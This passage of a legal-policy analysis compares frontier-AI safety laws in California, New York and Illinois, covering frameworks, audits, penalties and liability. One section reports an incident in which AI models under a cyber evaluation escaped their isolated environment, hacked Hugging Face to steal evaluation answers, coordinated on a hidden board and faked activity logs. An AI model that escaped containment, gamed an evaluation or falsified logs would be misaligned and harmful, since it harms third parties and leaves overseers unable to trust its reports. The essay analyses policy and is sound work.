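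Late amendments narrowed who has this protection, Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. It now covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of law. That law helps less in AI than in most industries because SB 53 leaves many dangerous decisions legal.

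Only the attorney general can seek a civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Even if nobody was harmed, the penalty applies to a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, report an incident, or comply with its own framework, or that makes a prohibited statement. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalty clause does not mention those developers.

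For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Take again the $30 million safeguard from the discussion of SB 1047. A developer that promised this safeguard and left it out would save:

$30 million − $1 million = $29 million

if the court found one violation. The legislature did not define a single violation, so a developer that skipped the same promised test on five models might owe for one violation or for five. SB 53 also lacks the express power to seek an injunction against a dangerous model that both SB 1047 and New York's 2025 bill contained.

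### What legislators cut

Several of these weak points date from the final weeks before passage. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the tech industry had lobbied to weaken the bill. The Assembly committee's two analyses show what changed.

| Subject | Drafts of summer 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
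| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue of a large developer | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Internal-use risk assessments | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable | Reportable if it results in death or injury |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it hurts someone or causes financial or property damage | Reportable if it hurts someone |
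| A model deceiving its developer | Reportable, outside tests designed to elicit it | Reportable if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Deploying a model that poses a catastrophic risk | The developer must publish its reasoning | No such requirement |
| Contractors as whistleblowers | Protected | Not protected |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

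The loss of the duty to publish reasoning has attracted less attention than the loss of audits, but it matters a great deal for the standard of safety. The duty would have required a developer to explain publicly why it was releasing a model that it knew posed a catastrophic risk. A jury could later have judged that explanation, although no regulator would have.

Some changes strengthened the bill. Lowering the threshold from 100 people to 50 widened the definition of catastrophic risk. The July 8 text required developers to "write, implement" and publish their plans, and legislators later added an explicit duty to comply with them.

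Without audits, the state has few ways to find out whether a company is complying. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

### Does the law reward weak promises?

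SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework, which makes some of the developer's promises legally binding. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will not release any model above a certain biological risk threshold until two outside laboratories have tested it. If it releases such a model after only one laboratory's test, it has violated SB 53, even if the model is harmless. Another developer, whose framework says it "considers external testing where appropriate", could release a similar model with no outside test and would probably still comply.

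The main objection to this kind of law is that a cautious company lawyer would therefore prefer the second sentence. SB 53 lacks SB 1047's requirements that the plan be detailed enough for outsiders to check and that it amount to reasonable care. A company can also keep its more ambitious commitments out of the legal document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy.

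The law's defenders can reply that customers, journalists, prospective employees and rival companies read these documents, as well as the attorney general. The list of ten matters makes it difficult for a developer to leave a topic out, and a framework that doesn't address outside testing looks bad beside one that promises it. If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can't drop a promise quietly.

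Publication makes it harder for a company to promise nothing, but comparison with rivals and the duty to justify changes exert less pressure than they appear to. Competition can lower standards as well as raise them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The legislature also set no test for a good justification, so "our competitors do not do this" would seem to be enough if it were true. The 30 days for publishing a justification may run after the change takes effect, in which case a company could drop a promise, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. A court might prevent this by holding the company to the published version until it publishes a new one, but the text is unclear on this.

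KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, reported in July 2026 that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had warned that many developers were quietly weakening their safety commitments. This suggests that compulsory publication has not been enough to prevent the retreat, though it doesn't show that SB 53 caused it, since competition alone could explain it.

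### "Due care" in the findings

SB 53 mentions a standard of care in its opening findings, where it has little force. The legislature declared there that it intended to create more transparency, "but collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This standard is close to Hand's formula. None of the sections that impose duties repeats it, and the penalty clause does not cover a failure to take due care. The Office of Emergency Services reproduces the sentence on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where developers submit their reports, but a state website cannot create a legal duty.

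Under the act, a court can evaluate whether a developer kept its promises and told the truth, but not whether it was careful enough. Brookings therefore overstates what the act does when it argues that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk creates a duty of care that the state can enforce in court.

The finding could still affect a close case, because courts must interpret the act liberally to carry out its purposes. It could help a court interpret a vague promise in a framework, though it could not add a promise the framework doesn't make. For example, if a framework promised "appropriate" safeguards and the developer argued that almost anything was appropriate, the attorney general could cite the finding to argue that the word means safeguards in proportion to the foreseeable risk.

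### A framework as evidence of negligence

The legislature also left ordinary negligence law intact. SB 53's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws, and the act does not limit existing rights or remedies. A victim can therefore sue a developer that fully complied with SB 53, and can use its published framework as evidence.

The framework would mainly help a claimant prove breach of duty. The claimant normally has to show that a precaution the developer failed to take was practical and worth the cost. If the developer's framework promised that precaution, the developer has more or less conceded both points. Courts commonly let a jury consider a company's violation of its own safety rules but don't treat it as conclusive, partly because companies would otherwise have a reason to set low standards for themselves.

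SB 53 may strengthen this evidence, because a large developer that breaks its framework also breaks a statute. Under California's rules of evidence, courts presume negligence when a violation of a statute injures someone the statute was meant to protect, in a way it was meant to prevent. The developer would reply that SB 53 is a transparency law and that the developer's own staff, not the legislature, wrote the broken rule. The claimant would point to the statute's duty to comply with the framework and its many references to catastrophic risk. The claimant seems to have the better argument if the developer skipped a promised safeguard, but a much weaker one if it only published a report late.

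Other companies' frameworks can also affect a developer's liability. Suppose that four of the five leading developers promise outside testing for biological risks and the fifth does not. The fifth still complies with SB 53. But if its model helps someone make a pathogen, the victims' lawyers can read the other four frameworks to the jury and rely on *The T.J. Hooper*, in which some tug owners' use of radios showed that the rest had taken too little care. They can add that the legislature's findings called publishing and using such frameworks "an industry best practice". This risk of tort liability is probably the strongest legal pressure against weak promises.

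A negligence claim is still available only after someone has been hurt. A developer can also use the documents to defend itself by showing that it followed a published plan much like other developers' plans. And if a company strengthens its framework after an accident, California's rules of evidence generally prevent the claimant from using the change to prove earlier negligence. Without that rule, companies would hesitate to improve their frameworks.

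### GPT-5.3-Codex

Developers do not need the state's approval for their frameworks, and the first public dispute about compliance came from outside critics. In February 2026, critics alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without doing what its own framework required for a model with the risk rating OpenAI had given it. The blog post *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (Intelligibberish, 2026) quotes Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who complained that instead of admitting it had not followed its plan, "it looks like OpenAI is saying that the criteria was ambiguous."

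If ambiguity excuses a developer, a vague framework is legally safer than a clear one, whether or not OpenAI was right about its own. Courts could discourage vagueness by reading unclear promises against the company that wrote them, as they often do with contracts, but they also hesitate to penalize anyone for breaking an unclear rule. *Trust but Verify* lists questions California still has to answer, including how detailed frameworks should be.

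### The Hugging Face hack

The larger test came in the summer, when OpenAI was evaluating how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had confined them to an isolated environment and switched off the filters that normally block such work. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, 2026, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

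Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, later summarized an investigation by the evaluation group METR. The investigation found that about 1,200 AI agents had discovered a hidden message board, 700 of them had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had been injured, which ruled out loss of control as a ground for reporting. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the deception category might apply but were unsure whether the hack met its elements. It was unclear whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. The test had been designed to elicit hacking but, as far as they knew, not an attack on a real company. The hardest element to satisfy was materially increased catastrophic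 risk, because the hack had caused little financial damage.

The case for reporting looks stronger now than it did then. METR's report appeared after the hearing, and faking activity logs is a fairly clear way of deceiving the people who monitor them. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also includes escaping a developer's control and carrying out an unsupervised cyberattack. It is still unclear whether the episode showed a greater risk of harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. That question would not have arisen under the July 2025 draft, which made a loss of control reportable if it caused financial damage, and deception reportable if it occurred outside a test designed to elicit it.

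Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible because SB 1047 covered models acting on their own, but the incident would also have had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have made a similar argument under that bill.

Parts of SB 53 other than the reporting rule might also apply. A framework must cover risks from internal use, and a developer that breaks its framework violates the act even if nothing reportable happens. Fortune (2026) reported in July that outside experts, including Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the models had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework. If they had, and OpenAI lacked the safeguards required at that level, it broke its framework. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold,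 and called the event "an unprecedented incident". Fortune (2026) also reported that in August OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. A framework is supposed to lead to that kind of decision, but only OpenAI could say when the threshold had been reached.

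At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Without audits, she had no routine way to know.

### The attorney general and the proposals of late 2026

In February 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta was already building an AI accountability program while investigating sexualized images made with xAI's chatbot, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office opened an investigation of OpenAI in September, after the Hugging Face hack. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the office subpoenaed the company around the beginning of October for more information about the security and risks of its models.

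Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) and *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Holtzclaw, 2026) describe the central allegation as a lack of adequate safeguards. SB 53 would not by itself support that allegation unless OpenAI had promised the safeguards in its framework or misled the public about them. But SB 53 leaves the state's other laws in force, and some may let a court consider directly whether the precautions were good enough.

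OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company wanted to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information, which would cover another incident like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI's proposal is narrower than Arnold and Llerena's, which would require reports of any event likely to change government or public understanding of the risks, including unexpected capabilities and security failures.

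Newsom went further on November 18, when his office recommended in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI developers. His office also proposed independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The state had recently enacted two laws that could provide some of the verification SB 53 lacks. One creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a registry of AI auditors. In December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

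The November recommendations would reverse SB 53's central choice, which was to let each developer set its own level of safety. In one sense this is what the working group had planned, since SB 53 was supposed to produce evidence for stronger rules. But the evidence about the Hugging Face hack came from the victim, from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and from researchers OpenAI chose to give access. OpenAI also limited what the researchers could examine, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked.

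## New York's RAISE Act as enacted in 2026: the ban removed

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that legislators then remove its ban on models that posed an unreasonable risk. They did so in a chapter amendment, S8828, which she signed on March 27, 2026. The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaces the whole article that legislators had passed in June 2025 with a new one, much of it copied from California's SB 53.

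The amendment also moved the act's starting date from March 19, 2026, the ninetieth day after its signing, to January 1, 2027. Hochul signed the amendment eight days after the original date, so the ban may formally have been in force for about a week, but no court ever applied it.

### The bargain

Hochul opened negotiations by proposing SB 53's text almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*. She treated this as her best offer, but the sponsors found it too weak to accept. The talks seemed to stall for a while. The final deal kept California's text as its base and added some of what the sponsors wanted.

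The sponsors gave up the ban, the neighboring duty to implement appropriate safeguards, and a test of company size based on spending on computing power. In place of that test, they accepted SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. The threshold may exempt startups with little revenue and also Chinese developers, which generally earn less, according to Route Fifty. The new definition of a frontier model also omits distilled models. The maximum penalties fell by 90%, and the act no longer expressly allows the attorney general to seek an injunction.

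Hochul accepted a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, more detailed safety plans, higher penalties for repeat violations, and a new oversight office with the power to write rules.

Route Fifty wrote that developers would now only have to provide a warning in their safety plans, and *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) described the change the same way. The enacted text doesn't require a warning. The nearest equivalent is the transparency report copied from SB 53. A reader might take an alarming result in the report as a warning, but the developer can release the model anyway.

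The sponsors still presented the deal as a victory. Gounardes called it "the strongest law in the country", and Bores said it proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". Their announcement, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists the ways the act goes beyond California's law but does not mention the ban.

The industry group Tech:NYC (2025), which had opposed the June bill, welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". According to a Taiwanese news report (張, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the act and told the *New York Times* that having similar laws in two large state economies was good for policy overall.

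### Where New York differs from California

| Subject | SB 53 | RAISE Act as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer approaches ten matters | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" them |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovering the incident | Within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the office accepts |
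| Filing needed to operate | None | A current disclosure statement |
| Cost of oversight | The state pays | Large developers share the cost |
| Power to write rules | No comparable general power | The new office can write rules to implement the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for some employees | No provision |

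New York's requirement that developers describe their frameworks "in detail" partly addresses the complaint that disclosure laws reward weak promises. A framework that says only that the developer "considers external testing where appropriate" would probably satisfy California's law. It looks too thin for New York's, under which the developer should have to explain when it brings in outside testers, what they examine and what it does with their findings. Such specific promises are easier to enforce, although a detailed framework can still be lax.

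The 72-hour clock matters mainly because it can start when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, and early evidence is often ambiguous. But New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so a developer still doesn't have to report a theft of model weights that hurts nobody. The Hugging Face hack would have raised the same doubts in New York as in California.

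The disclosure statement resembles a license in that a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York without one, under the codified text in Public.Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure*. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three people whom officials can contact. It doesn't have to show that any model is safe, and the act doesn't expressly allow the office to reject a statement because a model is dangerous.

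A company that fails to file faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of even the smallest covered company's revenue. The attorney general could also argue that the statement is a document the act requires the company to transmit, in which case the $1 million penalty would apply too.

New York's higher penalty for repeat violations makes some difference. Suppose a developer skips a test that it promised in its framework on five models in a row, and a court counts each model as a violation. The maximum penalties would be:

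- California: 5 × $1 million = $5 million
- New York: $1 million + (4 × $3 million) = $13 million

Both are still well below the cost of the $30 million safeguard in the earlier examples.

### Could the new office restore a standard of safety?

The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Its rulemaking power is the part of the deal most likely to matter later, because it could in theory restore by rule some of what legislators removed.

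The act lets the office "adopt rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office also "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that they would facilitate safety and transparency in keeping with the act's purpose. The examples listed, which are not exhaustive, all involve information: reports of what happened after a safety incident, the sharing of plans and protocols, and the sending of frameworks to the office.

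Within those limits, the office could define "in detail" so that a framework has to name the developer's tests, give its thresholds as numbers where possible, and specify what happens when a model crosses one. It could probably require a developer to publish its reasons for releasing a model that it knows poses a catastrophic risk, a duty that California's legislators cut from SB 53. It might also require developers to send it unredacted frameworks, since the act's right to redact covers only the documents they publish.

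The office would have trouble setting an acceptable level of risk, for example by prohibiting the release of any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. It would need to name the provision that this rule implements, and nothing in the act limits how much risk a developer may create. A court would surely also notice that legislators repealed a ban on unreasonable risk in the same bill that created the rulemaking power.

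In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court overturned a health council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on such restrictions and the council had made the policy choice for them. An AI office that revived the ban by regulation would be in a worse position than the council, since legislators passed the ban and then removed it.

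The office could reply that the act refers to safety as well as transparency, and that its findings include California's sentence about developers taking due care. A framework must also describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before deploying a model, so the office might try to define what is adequate. But the duty is to describe the review, and a definition that some developers' safeguards could fail to meet would turn it into a duty to have adequate safeguards, which is close to what legislators repealed.

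A more defensible rule would require every framework to state the level of risk at which the developer will not deploy a model. The developer would still choose the level, so the office could present the rule as a requirement for detail. Because the act requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, each would then be subject to a release ban it wrote itself. This is probably as close as the office can get to the old ban without new legislation. A developer could still challenge the rule by arguing that the act requires it to disclose whatever policy it has, not to adopt a particular kind of policy.

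New legislation is the surer way to restore a substantive standard. The office must recommend any changes to the act in annual reports that begin in January 2028, but politicians may act sooner. In September 2026 Hochul said the state could look at an AI "kill switch", a way for a company or the government to turn off a model in an emergency. The idea resembles the full-shutdown duty in SB 1047. Edwards called her announcement a "significant about-face", since Hochul had weakened the act less than a year earlier. On the same day, Clark (2026) reported in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act* that a new state bill, the TERMINATOR Act, would add to the RAISE Act's safeguards in several significant ways.

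### Preparing for January 2027

Hochul announced the office, called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in July 2026 (WXXI News, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*, 2026). It had no full-time staff until September, when she appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) describes him as a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company.

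DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers have until January 1 to register. A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead the unit. It will also develop policy proposals, and was still hiring. James's office had already publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous or potentially illegal AI development, which may partly make up for the act's lack of whistleblower provisions.

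The state is also paying for some technical expertise. On the day the portal opened, Hochul announced an AI safety research center at Binghamton University, funded by $30 million from Bloomberg co-founder Tom Secunda and $25 million from the state and its university system. Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026) quotes a Politico report that more than 80 researchers will contribute and that Hochul's office hopes they will scrutinize developers' frameworks.

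The center could tell DIGIT that a developer's threshold is reckless or that its tests don't measure what the developer claims. The attorney general could sue if the developer had made a misleading statement about its risks. The state could criticize a developer that honestly published a reckless threshold, but could not penalize it under the act.

### What developers said about withholding unsafe models

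On October 5, 2026, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified before the New York City Council. They defended their safety systems but avoided committing unequivocally not to deploy models that fail an independent evaluation, according to EFE's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad* (2026). Such a voluntary commitment would have served part of the repealed ban's purpose.

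*AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, did not know the figure and thought it didn't matter whether it was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". She offered her own standard, saying that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that they can keep them under human control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

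Taken literally, Dwyer's standard is stricter than the ban that New York repealed. It applies to training as well as release, and the developer has to make the case for safety, whereas under the ban the attorney general would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. It also resembles the reasonable assurance standard that critics of SB 1047 had called impossible to meet. But it covers only loss of control, not misuse by criminals. Dwyer described it in a remark at a hearing, and the RAISE Act would hold OpenAI to it only if the company wrote it into its framework.

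The council was considering its own proposals, including one to require third-party approval for AI systems in the city. That requirement would be closer to a test for release than anything in the state's act.

### What federal action could change

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and created a task force to challenge state laws that conflicted with that policy. A White House official told Spangler that a patchwork of state laws would undermine American innovation and that the most restrictive states "should not dictate national AI policy".

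An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a court that the RAISE Act violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. It might argue that the act burdens interstate commerce, or that it compels companies to speak, as NetChoice argued about the June bill. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, which helps the state answer the commerce argument, but any popular chatbot operates there.

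Congress has more power, because a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. The effect of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would depend on how broadly its final text displaced state rules. A narrow provision might replace only state disclosure and reporting duties, while a broad one could also stop New York from passing a kill-switch law or a new release ban. If it covered negligence claims, it would remove the main way a court can still ask whether a developer took reasonable care. Federal rules could also coexist with New York's, since the RAISE Act lets DIGIT accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict, as long as developers send the office copies of their reports.

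The accord Trump signed in late September 2026 poses no such threat because its steps are voluntary. Izaguirre reported that it largely lets companies police themselves.

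## Illinois in 2026: a disclosure law and a proposed liability shield

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. It is a disclosure law like California's and New York's, but it also requires an annual audit. In the same session, legislators considered SB 3444, which would have protected developers from most lawsuits over the disasters that frontier laws aim to prevent.

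The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the bill before it passed, Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

### What SB 315 requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, borrows from both earlier laws. Like California's, it requires a large developer to publish and follow a frontier AI framework covering the same ten matters, publish a transparency report with each new model, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Like New York's, it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and share the cost of oversight, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each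 later one. Only the attorney general can seek them. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

The Illinois act does not require reasonable care or prohibit releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It requires only the safeguards that a developer chooses to promise. Legislators also left out the sentence about "due care" that appears in California's and New York's findings. The Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, nevertheless described the law in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats as "putting responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

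Illinois gives whistleblowers somewhat more protection than California does. Its general Whistleblower Act already protects any employee who tells a government agency, in good faith, about a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. An engineer outside the safety team could therefore report a reckless but legal release, though probably few such engineers work in Illinois.

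### What the auditor checks

From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that this duty has "no analog in California or New York law". The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever unredacted material the job reasonably requires, though the developer may require the auditor to read it on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

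The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks and disclosure, explain any material deviation, and recommend better ways to ensure compliance. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

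Illinois officials may see no more of a developer's audit report than the public does. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general demand the full report, but the Illinois act gives officials access "with redactions, upon request". Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, though nothing expressly requires a developer to provide one.

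Even so, the audit fills a large gap in SB 53. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move "from transparency to verification". When critics alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework, no outsider had both access to the records and a duty to settle the question. In Illinois, an auditor would have to decide whether such a release was a material deviation from the framework.

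The audit doesn't directly cover incident reports, because a different section of the act requires them. An auditor could still check whether the developer followed its framework's procedure for handling incidents.

### Keeping promises and making good ones

Illinois requires an audit of whether a developer did what it promised, but not of whether those promises were good enough.

Suppose a developer's framework commits it to asking each new model 200 biology questions, and to adding safeguards if the model gets more than 90% right. The auditor can check that staff asked the questions, marked the answers honestly and applied the threshold. But the developer would pass the audit even if the questions had little to do with making a weapon, or if a model that scored 85% could already help a terrorist. The framework must describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations", but the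 auditor only has to confirm that the developer carried out that review.

The audit covers the section containing the ban on misleading statements, which widens the auditor's job a little. If a developer publicly calls a model low-risk while its own tests suggest otherwise, the auditor should report a violation. That requires reading the safety evidence and forming some view of what it means. An honest and reasonable mistake about the risk would not be a violation, however dangerous the model turned out to be.

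Illinois had considered this kind of audit in 2025, when Representative Daniel Didech, later SB 315's House sponsor, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*. Under that bill, an auditor would have assessed whether a developer had complied with its own protocol. Compliance with SB 1047, by contrast, included taking reasonable care, so an auditor would also have had to judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate.

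Compliance audits may encourage companies to make fewer and weaker promises, since each one will be checked. New York's law works against this by requiring developers to describe their frameworks "in detail". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three states have effectively created a national standard. If developers respond with one framework for all three, Illinois auditors will check promises that New York's law has made more specific.

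Audit reports will also matter in negligence cases. A report that a developer skipped a promised test would help someone the model later injured. A clean report would help the developer, but it should not be strong evidence of reasonable care, because the auditor will not have considered whether the developer's precautions were sufficient.

### The protection in SB 3444

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 on February 4, 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, provided that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it had not "intentionally or recklessly" caused them and had met two conditions about its safety documents.

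The bill covered almost the same critical harms as New York's 2025 bill: at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model committing a crime on its own.

To qualify for the liability shield, the developer had to publish a safety and security protocol and follow it until it released the model. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of matters such as tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity. At release, the developer also had to publish a transparency report summarizing its test results and what it had done about any risks. It could skip both documents if it foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

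The bill required developers to publish these documents only if they wanted the liability protection, and this condition was easy to meet. Compliance with another state's "substantially similar" law also counted, so a developer already obeying SB 53 could probably have claimed the protection without publishing anything new. The protocol condition ended at release, so a developer that stopped monitoring for misuse a week after launch would still have met it, though a court might have found the decision reckless.

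The threshold would have given developers the most protection in the cases where the public most needed them to be careful. If a developer's negligence helped someone carry out a chemical attack that seriously injured 99 people, all of them could sue the developer for negligence, but if the attack seriously injured 100, none of them could.

### Negligence and recklessness

SB 3444 did not define recklessness. A reckless person knows about the danger, or knows facts that make it obvious, and goes ahead anyway, while a negligent person may never have noticed it. The Restatement (Third) of Torts adds that the missing precaution must have been so little burden, compared with the risk, that leaving it out shows indifference.

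Under Hand's formula, omitting a precaution is negligent whenever its burden B is less than the expected harm P × L. It is reckless only if B is a small fraction of P × L and the defendant had the necessary knowledge. Take a $30 million safeguard that would remove a 1% chance of $10 billion of damage:

P × L = 1% × $10 billion = $100 million

Leaving out the safeguard is negligent because its $30 million cost is less than $100 million. It is probably not reckless, because that cost is not trivial compared with $100 million. The victims could recover their losses from the developer under ordinary negligence law if they proved the rest of their case, but they would probably get nothing from it under SB 3444. If the safeguard had cost $100,000 and executives had ignored a memo about the danger, the victims would have had a good case under either standard.

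Under ALARP, by contrast, a British employer might have to pay for the safeguard even if it cost somewhat more than $100 million.

The change would also have affected the evidence victims needed. They can show negligence using expert witnesses and evidence of what other developers did, but to show recklessness they usually need emails, test results or testimony about what people inside the company knew. The need for this internal evidence would have given developers even more reason not to investigate their own models. Victims could still have sued the attacker, but a terrorist probably couldn't compensate hundreds of people.

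The bill did not specify who had the burden of proving whether a developer qualified for the liability shield. Courts often require a defendant who claims a statutory protection to show that it qualifies, so an Illinois court might have made the developer prove that it had not been reckless, which would have helped victims considerably.

### Supporters, opponents and the bill's fate

OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying that the approach reduces the risk of serious harm but still lets people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The company also hoped that state laws would inform a national framework.

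One can reasonably argue for some protection, because a jury may have to judge a developer's precautions years later, and a single catastrophe could bankrupt a company that had made an ordinary mistake. But SB 3444 offered very little safety in return, especially since California already required large developers to publish similar documents without protecting them from lawsuits.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since developers would have remained liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct. Gabriel Weil, who had criticized SB 1047 for demanding too little, more accurately told Munis that developers would get "near total protection" from liability for extreme events. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that the law on highly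 dangerous activities usually disregards the defendant's state of mind, so requiring intent or recklessness set the bar "very low" for developers.

Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans and made developers liable for certain harms to children. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), Edly-Allen's own liability proposal, was introduced a day after SB 3444. It set out rules for suing AI developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

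SB 315 creates no new right to sue, but it preserves all existing rights and remedies, including negligence claims over catastrophes. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page shows that the Senate returned SB 3444 to its Assignments Committee on May 22, one day after passing SB 315. Cunningham became a co-sponsor of SB 315 the following week. Senators could still revive SB 3444 until the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

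### Massachusetts

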